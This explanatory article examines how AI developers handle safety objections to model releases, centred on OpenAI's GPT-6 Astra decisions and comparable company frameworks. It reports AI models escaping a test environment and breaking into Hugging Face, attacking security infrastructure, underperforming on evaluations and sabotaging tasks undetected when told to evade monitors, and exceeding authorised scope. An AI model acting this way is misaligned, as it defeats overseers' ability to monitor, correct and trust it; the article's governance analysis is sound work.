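# Procedures for handling safety objections to AI model releases

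## How a model release is decided and where an objection enters

A company that has trained a new artificial intelligence (AI) model must make a release decision about whether to make the model available, to whom, and under what safeguards. A safety objection is a claim by an employee or an outside reviewer that the proposed release carries an unacceptable risk, or that the evidence of its safety is too thin. Every developer has some procedure, written or not, that determines whether an objection stops the release, changes it or is set aside. The central question about any such procedure is whether it gets objections answered on their merits or only makes them easier to override.

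AI companies began to publish rules for release decisions in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. Nine of the twelve policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions under which the company will halt a deployment. These conditions do not settle who decides whether a particular model meets them, and many objections arise over that decision.

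Older industries handle similar decisions through risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides this process into five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing their likelihood and consequences, evaluating whether they are acceptable, and mitigating those that are not. The release decision belongs mostly to evaluation. But the company sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, so a dispute just before a release may be about a choice the company made, or failed to make, much earlier.

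### From a trained model to staged access

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 illustrates the stages of a release decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the written rules. It covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's two safety statements about the launch describe its tests and conclusions but not its committee's deliberations, so the written rules are the better guide to the committee stage.

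Staff first check whether the framework applies. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability and that no existing safeguards report addresses. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's internal committee for these reviews, settles ambiguous cases. Even at this stage, someone can object, such as an engineer who thinks a supposedly minor update needs a full review.

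Staff next run automated capability evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" one opens an unprecedented new route. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the test's material in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 more recent serious flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it build a complete attack on a hardened web browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. At this stage, an objector can argue that the tests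 were too weak to reveal what the model can do.

A Safeguards Report follows, listing the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any known limitations. For Astra, OpenAI considered two routes to harm, misuse by a malicious user and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. An objector can argue that the report has missed a route to harm, or that good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence about behaviour outside it.

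The SAG weighs both reports. OpenAI's rules allow it to recommend deployment, request further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other safeguards or conditions. Objections formally enter the process at this stage. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

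Approval rarely means access for everyone at once. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with plans to include more defenders later. Each time a developer expands access, it makes another release decision, and what happens among the first users can be grounds for a new objection.

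Any OpenAI employee, including those who sit on no committee, can report a suspected violation of the framework or a concern about its implementation. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. Most would have little to base an objection on without that summary.

The actual sequence was less orderly than the written one. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on it until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard,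 and the framework contains no such standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a revision was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and a reviewer could fairly have asked which standard it had used.

The August pause also shows why a release decision can come before any customer sees the model. Wide use inside a company exposes its systems, its research and sometimes the internet to the model's mistakes. OpenAI now treats research in closed environments, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

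At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an objection takes the form of a comment on a draft Risk Report, and it may come well before or well after the release it concerns. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a report every three to six months, covering many models together, and the company solicits internal criticism of the draft. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They send the decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

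### What an objection can claim

Some objections present evidence of danger, and OpenAI had such evidence about Astra. Its staff monitor the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that these results came largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, and that extra monitoring would cover all external use in which the model operates tools.

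Other objections concern missing or rushed evidence. Someone can object on these grounds without believing that the model is dangerous, if they think nobody has done the work to find out. The suspected contamination in ExploitBench raised this kind of doubt, which a new test could resolve. A safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, makes such gaps easier to see because each claim needs its own support. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats full safety cases as an aspiration and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

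The hardest objections to resolve are disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers can accept the figure of 91.5% refusals and still disagree about whether the other 8.5% is acceptable. OpenAI's rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but set no numerical threshold. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is also a value judgement. More testing may narrow these disagreements but cannot end them. People often disguise them as requests for more evidence. A reviewer who thinks the risk is too high may ask for another month of tests because the company is more likely to agree to that. The company then runs the tests and considers the matter closed without having discussed whether the risk is acceptable.

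### Terms for what happens next

The same few terms describe what a procedure can do with an objection, whichever company uses it.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a release |
|---|---|---|
| Block | An objection that stops a proposal until the developer meets a set condition | Work on Astra stops until it meets stricter security controls, as in August 2026 |
| Veto | A block that nobody else in the organisation can lift | A safety committee refuses a release, and neither the chief executive nor the board can reverse the refusal |
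| Revised proposal | A changed release plan, written to answer an objection, that replaces the original | Reviewers object to general access to hacking skills, and the new plan admits only vetted defenders |
| Supermajority fallback | A vote above a simple majority that settles the matter when no agreed revision emerges | Nine reviewers cannot agree on a plan, and the release needs six votes |
| Escalation | Passing an unresolved objection to a higher or outside decision-maker | A committee member still objects after a second review, and the case goes to the board |
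| Override | A decision to release although an objection stands unresolved | The chief executive approves a launch that the safety committee advised against |
| Default outcome | What happens if nobody acts before the deadline | The review period ends on Friday without a decision, and the model stays internal |

The default outcome can matter as much as the formal powers. An objector has to win the argument before the deadline if the release goes ahead when reviewers don't reply. If the release waits for their replies instead, the people who want it have to win the argument, and a reviewer can delay them by not replying.

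### False releases and false blocks

A procedure can fail by releasing a model that is too dangerous (a false release) or by holding back one that is safe enough (a false block). Any rule that gives objections more power will tend to reduce false releases and increase false blocks, unless it also improves the judgements behind the objections.

Whether to release a model depends on how much would be lost through each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the model is too dangerous, *R* the loss from releasing it if it is, and *B* the loss from blocking it if it isn't. Releasing has the lower expected loss when *pR* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *R*). If *R* is 50 times *B*, the developer should release only when *p* is below 1/51, or about 2%. If *R* is 5 times *B*, the limit rises to 1/6, or about 17%. Two reviewers who both put the danger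 at 10% would therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used the first ratio and the other used the second, without either having misjudged the evidence.

A false block withholds a model's benefits. If the model can find software flaws, for example, defenders lose its help in repairing them. But the developer can usually correct a false block by releasing the model later, so the loss is mainly one of time. In 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model named Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding software bugs, then released a version several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. It is hard to say whether the first decision was a false block, because outsiders have little evidence of what an unreleased model would have done.

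Whether a developer can correct a false release depends on how it released the model. With hosted access, users send requests to a model that runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, restrict it or switch it off. An open-weight release gives others the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone who has them can copy the model, run it privately and modify it. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, warns that the original developers will then effectively be unable to decommission systems that others build with those weights. In the formula, the ability to withdraw a hosted model sets an upper limit on *R*, which an open-weight release removes.

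Withdrawing a model cannot undo an attack that a user has already carried out or take back instructions that a user has saved, and it helps only if the developer notices the problem. Still, hosted access and open weights differ enough that OpenAI counts releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new review, and calls for capability tests that account for outsiders retraining the model. Evidence that justified hosted access may not be enough to justify open weights, so an objection that failed earlier can succeed when the developer considers releasing the weights.

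### Substantive treatment and the four views

An objection receives substantive treatment when someone answers it on its merits, it can still change the plan, and the developer records the answer. An answer on the merits addresses the claim itself, for example by giving test results that show the attack fails against the production safeguards. Replying that the launch date is fixed does not address the claim. Consultation after the real decision does not count, because the objection can no longer change the plan. The record lets others check the answer later, including people who were not present and people who have since learned that the objector was right.

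The outcome alone does not show whether a company treated an objection substantively. A company can override an objection after properly considering it, or stop a release for commercial reasons without ever answering the safety claim. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In that case a safety concern plainly changed the plan, and OpenAI publicly explained why. OpenAI released the original Astra despite its reduced monitorability, but it recorded the finding and gave reasons that a critic can examine. It is unclear whether any argument about monitorability could have changed the decision by then.

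There are four competing views on which procedure best handles safety objections. The first is that a single accountable executive should hear the objections and then decide. The second is that a safety body should be able to block a release until the developer meets its conditions. The third, more deliberative view is that an objection should require the proposers to write a revised plan, with a supermajority vote only if the parties can't agree on a revision. The fourth is that unresolved objections should go to people outside management, because managers who want the release should not have the final say on objections to it.

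## The view that one accountable executive should decide

On this view, reviewers advise and one named person, usually the chief executive, decides. The executive must hear a safety objection but may override it. Supporters accept that some overrides will be wrong, but argue that a company decides better, and takes objections more seriously, when everyone knows who made the decision. OpenAI's published rules describe such an arrangement in detail, including what happens when the reviewers have not finished.

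### The case for a single decision-maker

The main argument for this view is that it makes clear who is responsible. If a committee of nine approves a model that later helps someone carry out a serious attack, each member can say that eight others agreed, or that the testing team supplied poor data, and the board will struggle to know whom to dismiss. When one executive decides, the board, a court and the public know whom to question. An executive who expects to have to explain a release also has a reason to find out beforehand whether a safety objection to it is correct.

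Another argument is that one executive can decide faster, which matters because evidence about a model can change within days, as it did for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that test results from the previous few days and expert assessments led the company to conclude, the night before publication, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A committee that meets monthly, or that needs everyone's agreement, might have taken weeks to reach that conclusion.

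Committees can also stop a release without objecting to it. Members can ask for one more test, postpone a meeting or fail to agree on the wording of a recommendation. If the model can't be released until the committee decides, these delays block it without anyone having to defend that outcome. An executive who can decide at any time prevents this. Objectors then have to persuade the executive, which encourages them to state what they think is wrong and what would fix it.

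Answering an objection often costs money, too, and a safety committee rarely controls the budget. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the computing it monitored. A committee can recommend such a system but cannot supply the chips. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes its leadership responsible for both deciding on release and providing resources for the safeguards, so the person who hears that the safeguards are too weak can also pay for better ones.

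Supporters can also argue from incentives. Suppose again that a false release harms society 50 times as much as a false block, so the company should accept up to about a 2% chance that a model is too dangerous. A reviewer whose whole job is safety might suffer badly from a false release and hardly at all from a false block. If a false release is 500 times as bad for that reviewer as a false block, they will oppose any release when the chance that the model is too dangerous exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. They would hold back a model with a 1% chance of being too dangerous, although society would be better off with its release. An executive has to answer for lost benefits as well as for harm, and so may strike a better balance.

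But the same calculation can count against letting the executive decide. A chief executive might lose a job and a reputation in a disaster, but faces angry investors over every delay. If the personal loss from a disaster is five times the loss from a delay, the executive will release a model whenever the chance of disaster is below about 17%. No board or court can impose a penalty in proportion to thousands of deaths, so accountability after the event weakens as the possible harm grows. The ratios are only illustrative, but the argument holds only if the executive's incentives are closer to society's than the reviewers' are, which will depend on the company's finances, its ownership and the law.

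### How OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits in

The SAG is a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or a designee, whom OpenAI's framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", makes the final decision and also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair's position is also meant to rotate.

The SAG's chair makes any final decision the group needs, and could recommend deployment even if most members thought the safeguards inadequate. The framework does not require the recommendation to include the dissenting members' views.

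The SAG considers the reports on capabilities and safeguards and what other developers' models already make possible, and it may seek independent expert opinion. Its three possible findings are to recommend deployment, to ask for more evaluation, or to call the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. None of these is a flat recommendation against release. Proposed changes help the people who have to respond by showing them what might make the release acceptable, but requiring them suits some objections less well. A reviewer who thinks nobody yet knows how to make a certain model safe would still have to suggest a remedy under the nearest available finding.

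Under the framework, the SAG should also strive for requests that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risks. A narrow request is easier to answer on its merits than a general call for more caution, and this duty discourages reviewers from blocking a release indirectly by requesting endless tests. But leadership has no matching duty to grant narrow, well-supported requests. The SAG's duty also favours objections about a particular safeguard over doubts about the whole body of evidence, such as a suspicion that the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

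The executive view is clearest in the framework's clause on delay, which lets OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation so that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The power is wider than its stated purpose, because leadership can proceed alone without waiting for a deadline to pass or showing that the SAG has delayed anything.

A narrower rule could have prevented stalling. OpenAI could give the SAG a fixed number of days, then send the case to the chief executive with whatever findings and objections the group had by then. The framework already has a fast track for urgent cases in which the company's understanding of a risk suddenly changes. OpenAI evidently thinks the SAG can work quickly when it must, which weakens the case for a general power to decide without it.

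Suppose the SAG recommends that only vetted defenders should have access to a model that can break into well-protected systems, but the chief executive wants a general launch. The SAG sends its recommendation and reasons. The chief executive can adopt the narrower plan, pay for stronger safeguards, or go ahead with the general launch and accept the remaining risk.

One rule appears to limit the last option by barring OpenAI from deploying a model with High capability unless its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The SAG assesses whether they do, but the chief executive makes all final decisions and could conclude, against the SAG's advice, that the safeguards are sufficient. Formally, this would be a finding that the launch complied with the framework, and no record would have to describe it as an override. An employee who reported a violation would have to argue that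 the SAG's assessment binds the chief executive, which the framework's text does not clearly support.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and to publish its own reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. Neither promise requires the chief executive to explain why the SAG was wrong. The framework is stricter about OpenAI lowering its own requirements because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI could apply similar conditions to rejecting a SAG recommendation, but has so far chosen not to.

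### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The first change put more of the reasoning in writing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The document draws on the SAG's recommendations.

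This gives a later critic something definite to check. If OpenAI justified a release by saying that its monitors catch most attacks, and the monitors then began to miss them, the critic could point to the written condition. But a justification of the release may not answer the people who opposed it, because an executive could describe all the evidence in favour of a launch and leave out the objection.

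The new governance framework did not change who has the power to decide. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment governance, and when OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework on 28 May, it called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The SAG, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and several other officers can all propose amendments to the governance framework. The company's lawyers oversee the amendment process, and OpenAI must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

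OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but the rewrite under way in August 2026 came too late for Astra. Most of the existing document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Its 1 September announcement that Astra had met the Critical threshold, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by early December.

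Supporters of executive authority could take this as evidence for their view, because the written rules fell behind the technology and someone still had to decide. But accountability also needs a standard. If nobody has specified what safeguards a Critical model requires, a board cannot easily tell whether the chief executive applied the rule badly or had no rule to apply.

In August, besides pausing work on Astra, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

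OpenAI also introduced a rule for emergencies that does not depend on the chief executive. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies to training, testing and other monitored activity, not to the decision to launch a product. Still, it suggests that the argument from speed supports a single executive only for some decisions, because when an hour's delay could matter, OpenAI relies on staff who can stop the work before any executive has studied the case.

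A dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose work included assessing catastrophic risks, raised the question of who informs the executive. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its account of the report. According to the correction, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

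When TNW added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. TNW treated the division of responsibility among senior staff in existing teams as undisputed. It argued, reasonably, that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner and get them fixed. But specialists in separate teams may each find the risk in their own area tolerable, with nobody responsible for the total, and those in teams that ship products may find it harder to object to a launch. OpenAI says that all the leaders report to Jain, so much depends on whether she assembles their findings and passes on their disagreements.

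TNW also observed that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision to slow work on Astra. The decision was fast and restrictive, but outsiders do not know who deserves credit for it, and they would not have known who was responsible if it had gone wrong. Even when a company's rules give one person the final decision, the public may be unable to tell whether that person made it.

OpenAI has since added more points at which someone must judge a model's safety. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. The safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment add further decisions, each about different safeguards. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company tests models' alignment (whether they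 behave as intended) for internal deployment and adds protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

These reviews let people object earlier, when the plan is easier to change. They also make it harder to hold one person accountable for every decision. A chief executive can study one launch in depth, but can hardly do the same for every long training run and every move between stages. The 2025 framework allows the chief executive to designate someone else, and frequent reviews make that more likely. Unless the company records who made each decision, several people will share the responsibility in practice while the rules still assign it to one.

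### How other developers assign the decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features that companies' safety policies share, and defines it as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. That definition covers quite different arrangements. The table compares OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

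| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Recorded dissent | Reasons for an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The SAG | The chief executive or a designee | No rule for dissent within the SAG | A written justification for accepting the risk, with no duty to answer the SAG |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal criticism goes to the board and the company's trust | An explanation of whether benefits justify risks |
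| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body | Silent | Silent |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Silent | Silent |
| Microsoft | Staff who submit a case for deployment | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Silent | Silent |
| xAI | No recommending body, but "risk owners" for particular risks | Silent | Silent | Silent |

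At Microsoft, much as at OpenAI, senior executives receive a recommendation and decide. The recommendation must include an argument that the developers have reduced the risk sufficiently and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to deploy the model, but it does not ensure that the executives also hear from someone who disagrees.

Google DeepMind allows external deployment of a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. That body could block a release if senior management cannot reverse its finding, but the framework does not specify whether management can. Meta gives the decision to a leadership team, which raises the problem of shared responsibility that supporters of a single executive complain about.

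Anthropic comes closest to combining executive authority with a record of dissent. Its board receives the internal criticism as well as the conclusion, so a director can compare them and ask why the criticism did not persuade the two officers who decided. But a general explanation of why benefits justify risks may not answer a particular critic's objection.

Microsoft or Meta may have internal procedures for handling dissent that their published policies do not describe. But employees and outsiders cannot hold a company to a procedure they do not know about, and a reviewer deciding whether to object may first want to know where the objection will go.

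*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, found these policies generally weak. It scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that work, including whether anyone is assigned to advise and challenge the decision-makers. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Because the scores depend on explicit commitments, a company could score well while breaking detailed promises, and would score badly if it had good habits but a vague document. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies have committed to do than of how they treat a reviewer who objects.

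### Whether the executive has to listen

The main criticism of OpenAI's arrangement is that the person who appoints the advisers can also ignore them. The chief executive, or a designee, chooses the SAG's members, decides each year whether to keep them, selects the chair who settles their disagreements, and can act without them. A chief executive would rarely need to override such a group. Members who want to remain useful may learn which objections leadership will consider and soften the others before writing them down. A record with no overrides could therefore mean either that the two sides cooperate well or that the advisers have given up on objecting.

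Commercial pressure makes this more worrying. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and TNW reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. OpenAI had already dissolved two earlier safety teams. Jan Leike, who led one of them before leaving in 2024, told the *Financial Times* that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". He left two years before the Astra decisions, so his remark is better evidence of a long-running dispute than of how the SAG handled that model.

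Defenders reply that someone must appoint the advisers, and that the chief executive needs good advice more than anyone else. Management normally appoints engineers, lawyers and finance officers, and many of them regularly give their employers unwelcome news. An adviser with no power to block a launch may speak more freely, since raising a doubt does not by itself stop something hundreds of colleagues have worked on. The board can also reverse the executive's decision.

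They can also point to OpenAI's conduct. The company slowed its own research in August, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing safety tests. These cases rule out the strongest form of the criticism, that an executive under commercial pressure will always release. They are weaker evidence about how disagreements are resolved. If the leadership shared the reviewers' concerns, the cases show that it was cautious, but not what happens when the reviewers are worried and the chief executive is not.

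The comparison with lawyers and finance officers is also imperfect, because a company lawyer can cite statutes and professional duties that the chief executive did not write. The SAG applies a framework that OpenAI's leadership can amend after hearing the SAG's recommendation. The framework's central test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, also leaves much to judgement. Without an outside standard to cite, the SAG depends more than a lawyer does on the goodwill of the person it advises.

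A company could address much of the criticism while leaving the decision with the executive. It could require the chief executive to reply in writing to each unresolved objection before release and send both documents to the board. It could let members of the advisory group attach their own dissents, as NASA's formal dissent procedures let engineers record their disagreement. It could also fix the members' terms so that leadership could not remove them or decline to renew them soon after an unwelcome recommendation. The executive could still release the model on the same day.

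A duty to reply to objections in writing has drawbacks. Reviewers might raise trivial objections to force a reply, and executives might have lawyers draft replies that avoid conceding anything. A written reply to an objection that later proved correct would also be damaging evidence in court, so some executives would prefer to reply in conversation. But supporters of this view justify the executive's power by saying that one person will answer for the result. It is hard to see how that person can do so if nobody can find out what the objection was or why the executive rejected it.

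## The view that a safety body should be able to block a release

Supporters of a blocking power want a safety body that can stop a release until the developer meets stated conditions. They think that requiring a chief executive to answer objections in writing leaves the main problem unsolved, because the executive can still send the answer and release the model the same day. They would not let the people who want the release set the safety body's findings aside. Some would allow the board of directors to lift the block, while others want a veto that nobody in the company could lift.

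### Why advice may not be enough

The argument starts from a conflict of interest. Before a release, a company must judge whether the safeguards meet its standard and whether the launch is good for the business. Executives are well placed to judge the business case, but if they also judge the safeguards, the prospect of a launch can bias how they read the evidence, even when they are honest. A blocking power takes only the safety judgement away from them, so they can still decline to launch a model that the safety body has cleared.

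Deadlines make the conflict worse. A delay immediately hurts the people deciding, while the harm from a wrongly approved release is uncertain, may come months later and falls mostly on outsiders. An executive who ignores a warning will usually face no consequences, because even a release with a 10% chance of disaster avoids it nine times in ten. The Sun Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush their tests before a May 2024 launch, and advisers in that position have little to bargain with.

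If a safety body can block a release, the product team has to satisfy its reviewers rather than wait for them to make a persuasive case. That gives the team a reason to ask, well before the release decision, which tests the reviewers will want. OpenAI's stricter training requirements of August 2026 also put the burden on the people who wanted to proceed. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

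The case for a veto is strongest for releases such as open weights, which a company cannot withdraw if the safety body's objection later proves correct.

### The proposal to end OpenAI's override

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, made the best-known recent demand for a blocking power in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies and gave OpenAI's safety framework a C+, second only to Anthropic's B-. One of the institute's main recommendations to OpenAI was to remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG, which currently only advises.

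The reviewers took this view because they found binding authority and independent oversight weak across the industry. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's named no decision-making authority, which made its risk thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also objected to developers reserving the right to relax their requirements if competitors did not apply similar ones. On this reasoning, OpenAI's override is one of several ways a company can publish a safety limit and later decide not to follow it.

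This criticism of the written rules is fair, but it does little to support the proposed remedy. The institute did not estimate how many releases the change would wrongly block, or explain who would settle a dispute if the SAG was wrong. Its panel used indicators developed by SaferAI, so the panel's low opinion of the frameworks is not wholly independent of SaferAI's. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI slowed its own research and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

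Ending the override would not be enough to create a working block. OpenAI's leadership would still appoint the SAG's members and could still act without them, and the SAG would still be unable to refuse a release outright. The recommendation also leaves the role of OpenAI's directors unclear. Since December 2023, they have been able to stop a release that management considers safe, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, but that is different from a power to lift the SAG's block. The SAG could also block only the releases brought to it. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about moving models between stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which does not commit the company to bringing it every case.

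The institute separately urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely within the company. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of such use. Blocking the public launch at that point would have been too late to prevent any harm inside the company.

### Designs for a body with the final say

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues recommended that each company divide responsibility for internal deployment between two groups. An Internal Deployment Team of employees would test a model before staff could use it, apply technical restrictions and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then make the final decision and, if it approved the model, specify who could use it and for what purposes.

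After approval, the overseeing board could still review daily usage, audit who had access, require further outside assessment and reopen a case after a near miss. Stix and colleagues preferred a board of independent experts to one of employees, because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. For models that raise national security concerns, they suggested that officials from selected government agencies could serve instead.

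Under this division of labour, the people who decide depend on a report by the company's own staff. The power to call in outside experts partly addresses this weakness. The way members are appointed is harder to fix, because in the expert version the company would choose them. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that an external board can fail if others have the authority to disband or overrule it. They cited the fate of OpenAI's previous board of directors, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, though he soon returned.

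Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examined the design choices in more detail in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They defined an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and considered overseeing model releases as one of its possible jobs. Several of their examples come from Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content and was the only ethics board they found that could make binding decisions.

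| Choice | Options and examples | Why it matters for a block |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company's directors or a special committee choose the first members, and the board can choose later ones itself | A company that keeps choosing members can change the board's direction over time |
| Term and removal | Members of Meta's board serve three years, renewable twice; removal can require a special majority and a special reason | Members can refuse a release without risking their seats |
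| Quorum | Anything from one member to all of them | A high quorum lets absent members prevent a decision |
| Majority | More than half of all members, more than half of those present, or a higher share such as 67% | The rule sets how many members it takes to stop or approve a release |
| Bindingness | Advice only, or a contract that a court can enforce | Without a contract, the board relies on publicity, resignations and pressure from staff |
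| Funding | Direct payments, or several years' money placed in a trust | A company can use yearly payments as leverage |

A board's voting rules can decide whether a release is blocked. Suppose a board has ten members and seven attend. A decision takes six votes if it needs a majority of the full board, but only four if it needs a majority of those present. Those four could block a release if the motion is to block it, or let it through if the motion is to approve it. Schuett and colleagues warned that a high quorum or majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction is cautious depends on whether the release is held or goes ahead when the board fails to act.

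A company can bind itself by contract to follow an external board's rulings, but the worst legal consequence of breaking that promise is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. They also described a compromise that stops short of a veto, in which the company's directors can override the ethics board only by the same voting majority that it achieved. If six of the ethics board's nine members voted against a release, the directors would need a two-thirds majority to proceed.

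Two failures before 2023 show how much a safety body depends on the company's cooperation. Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Even a board with the power to block the plan could not have used it if Axon had failed to bring it the plan.

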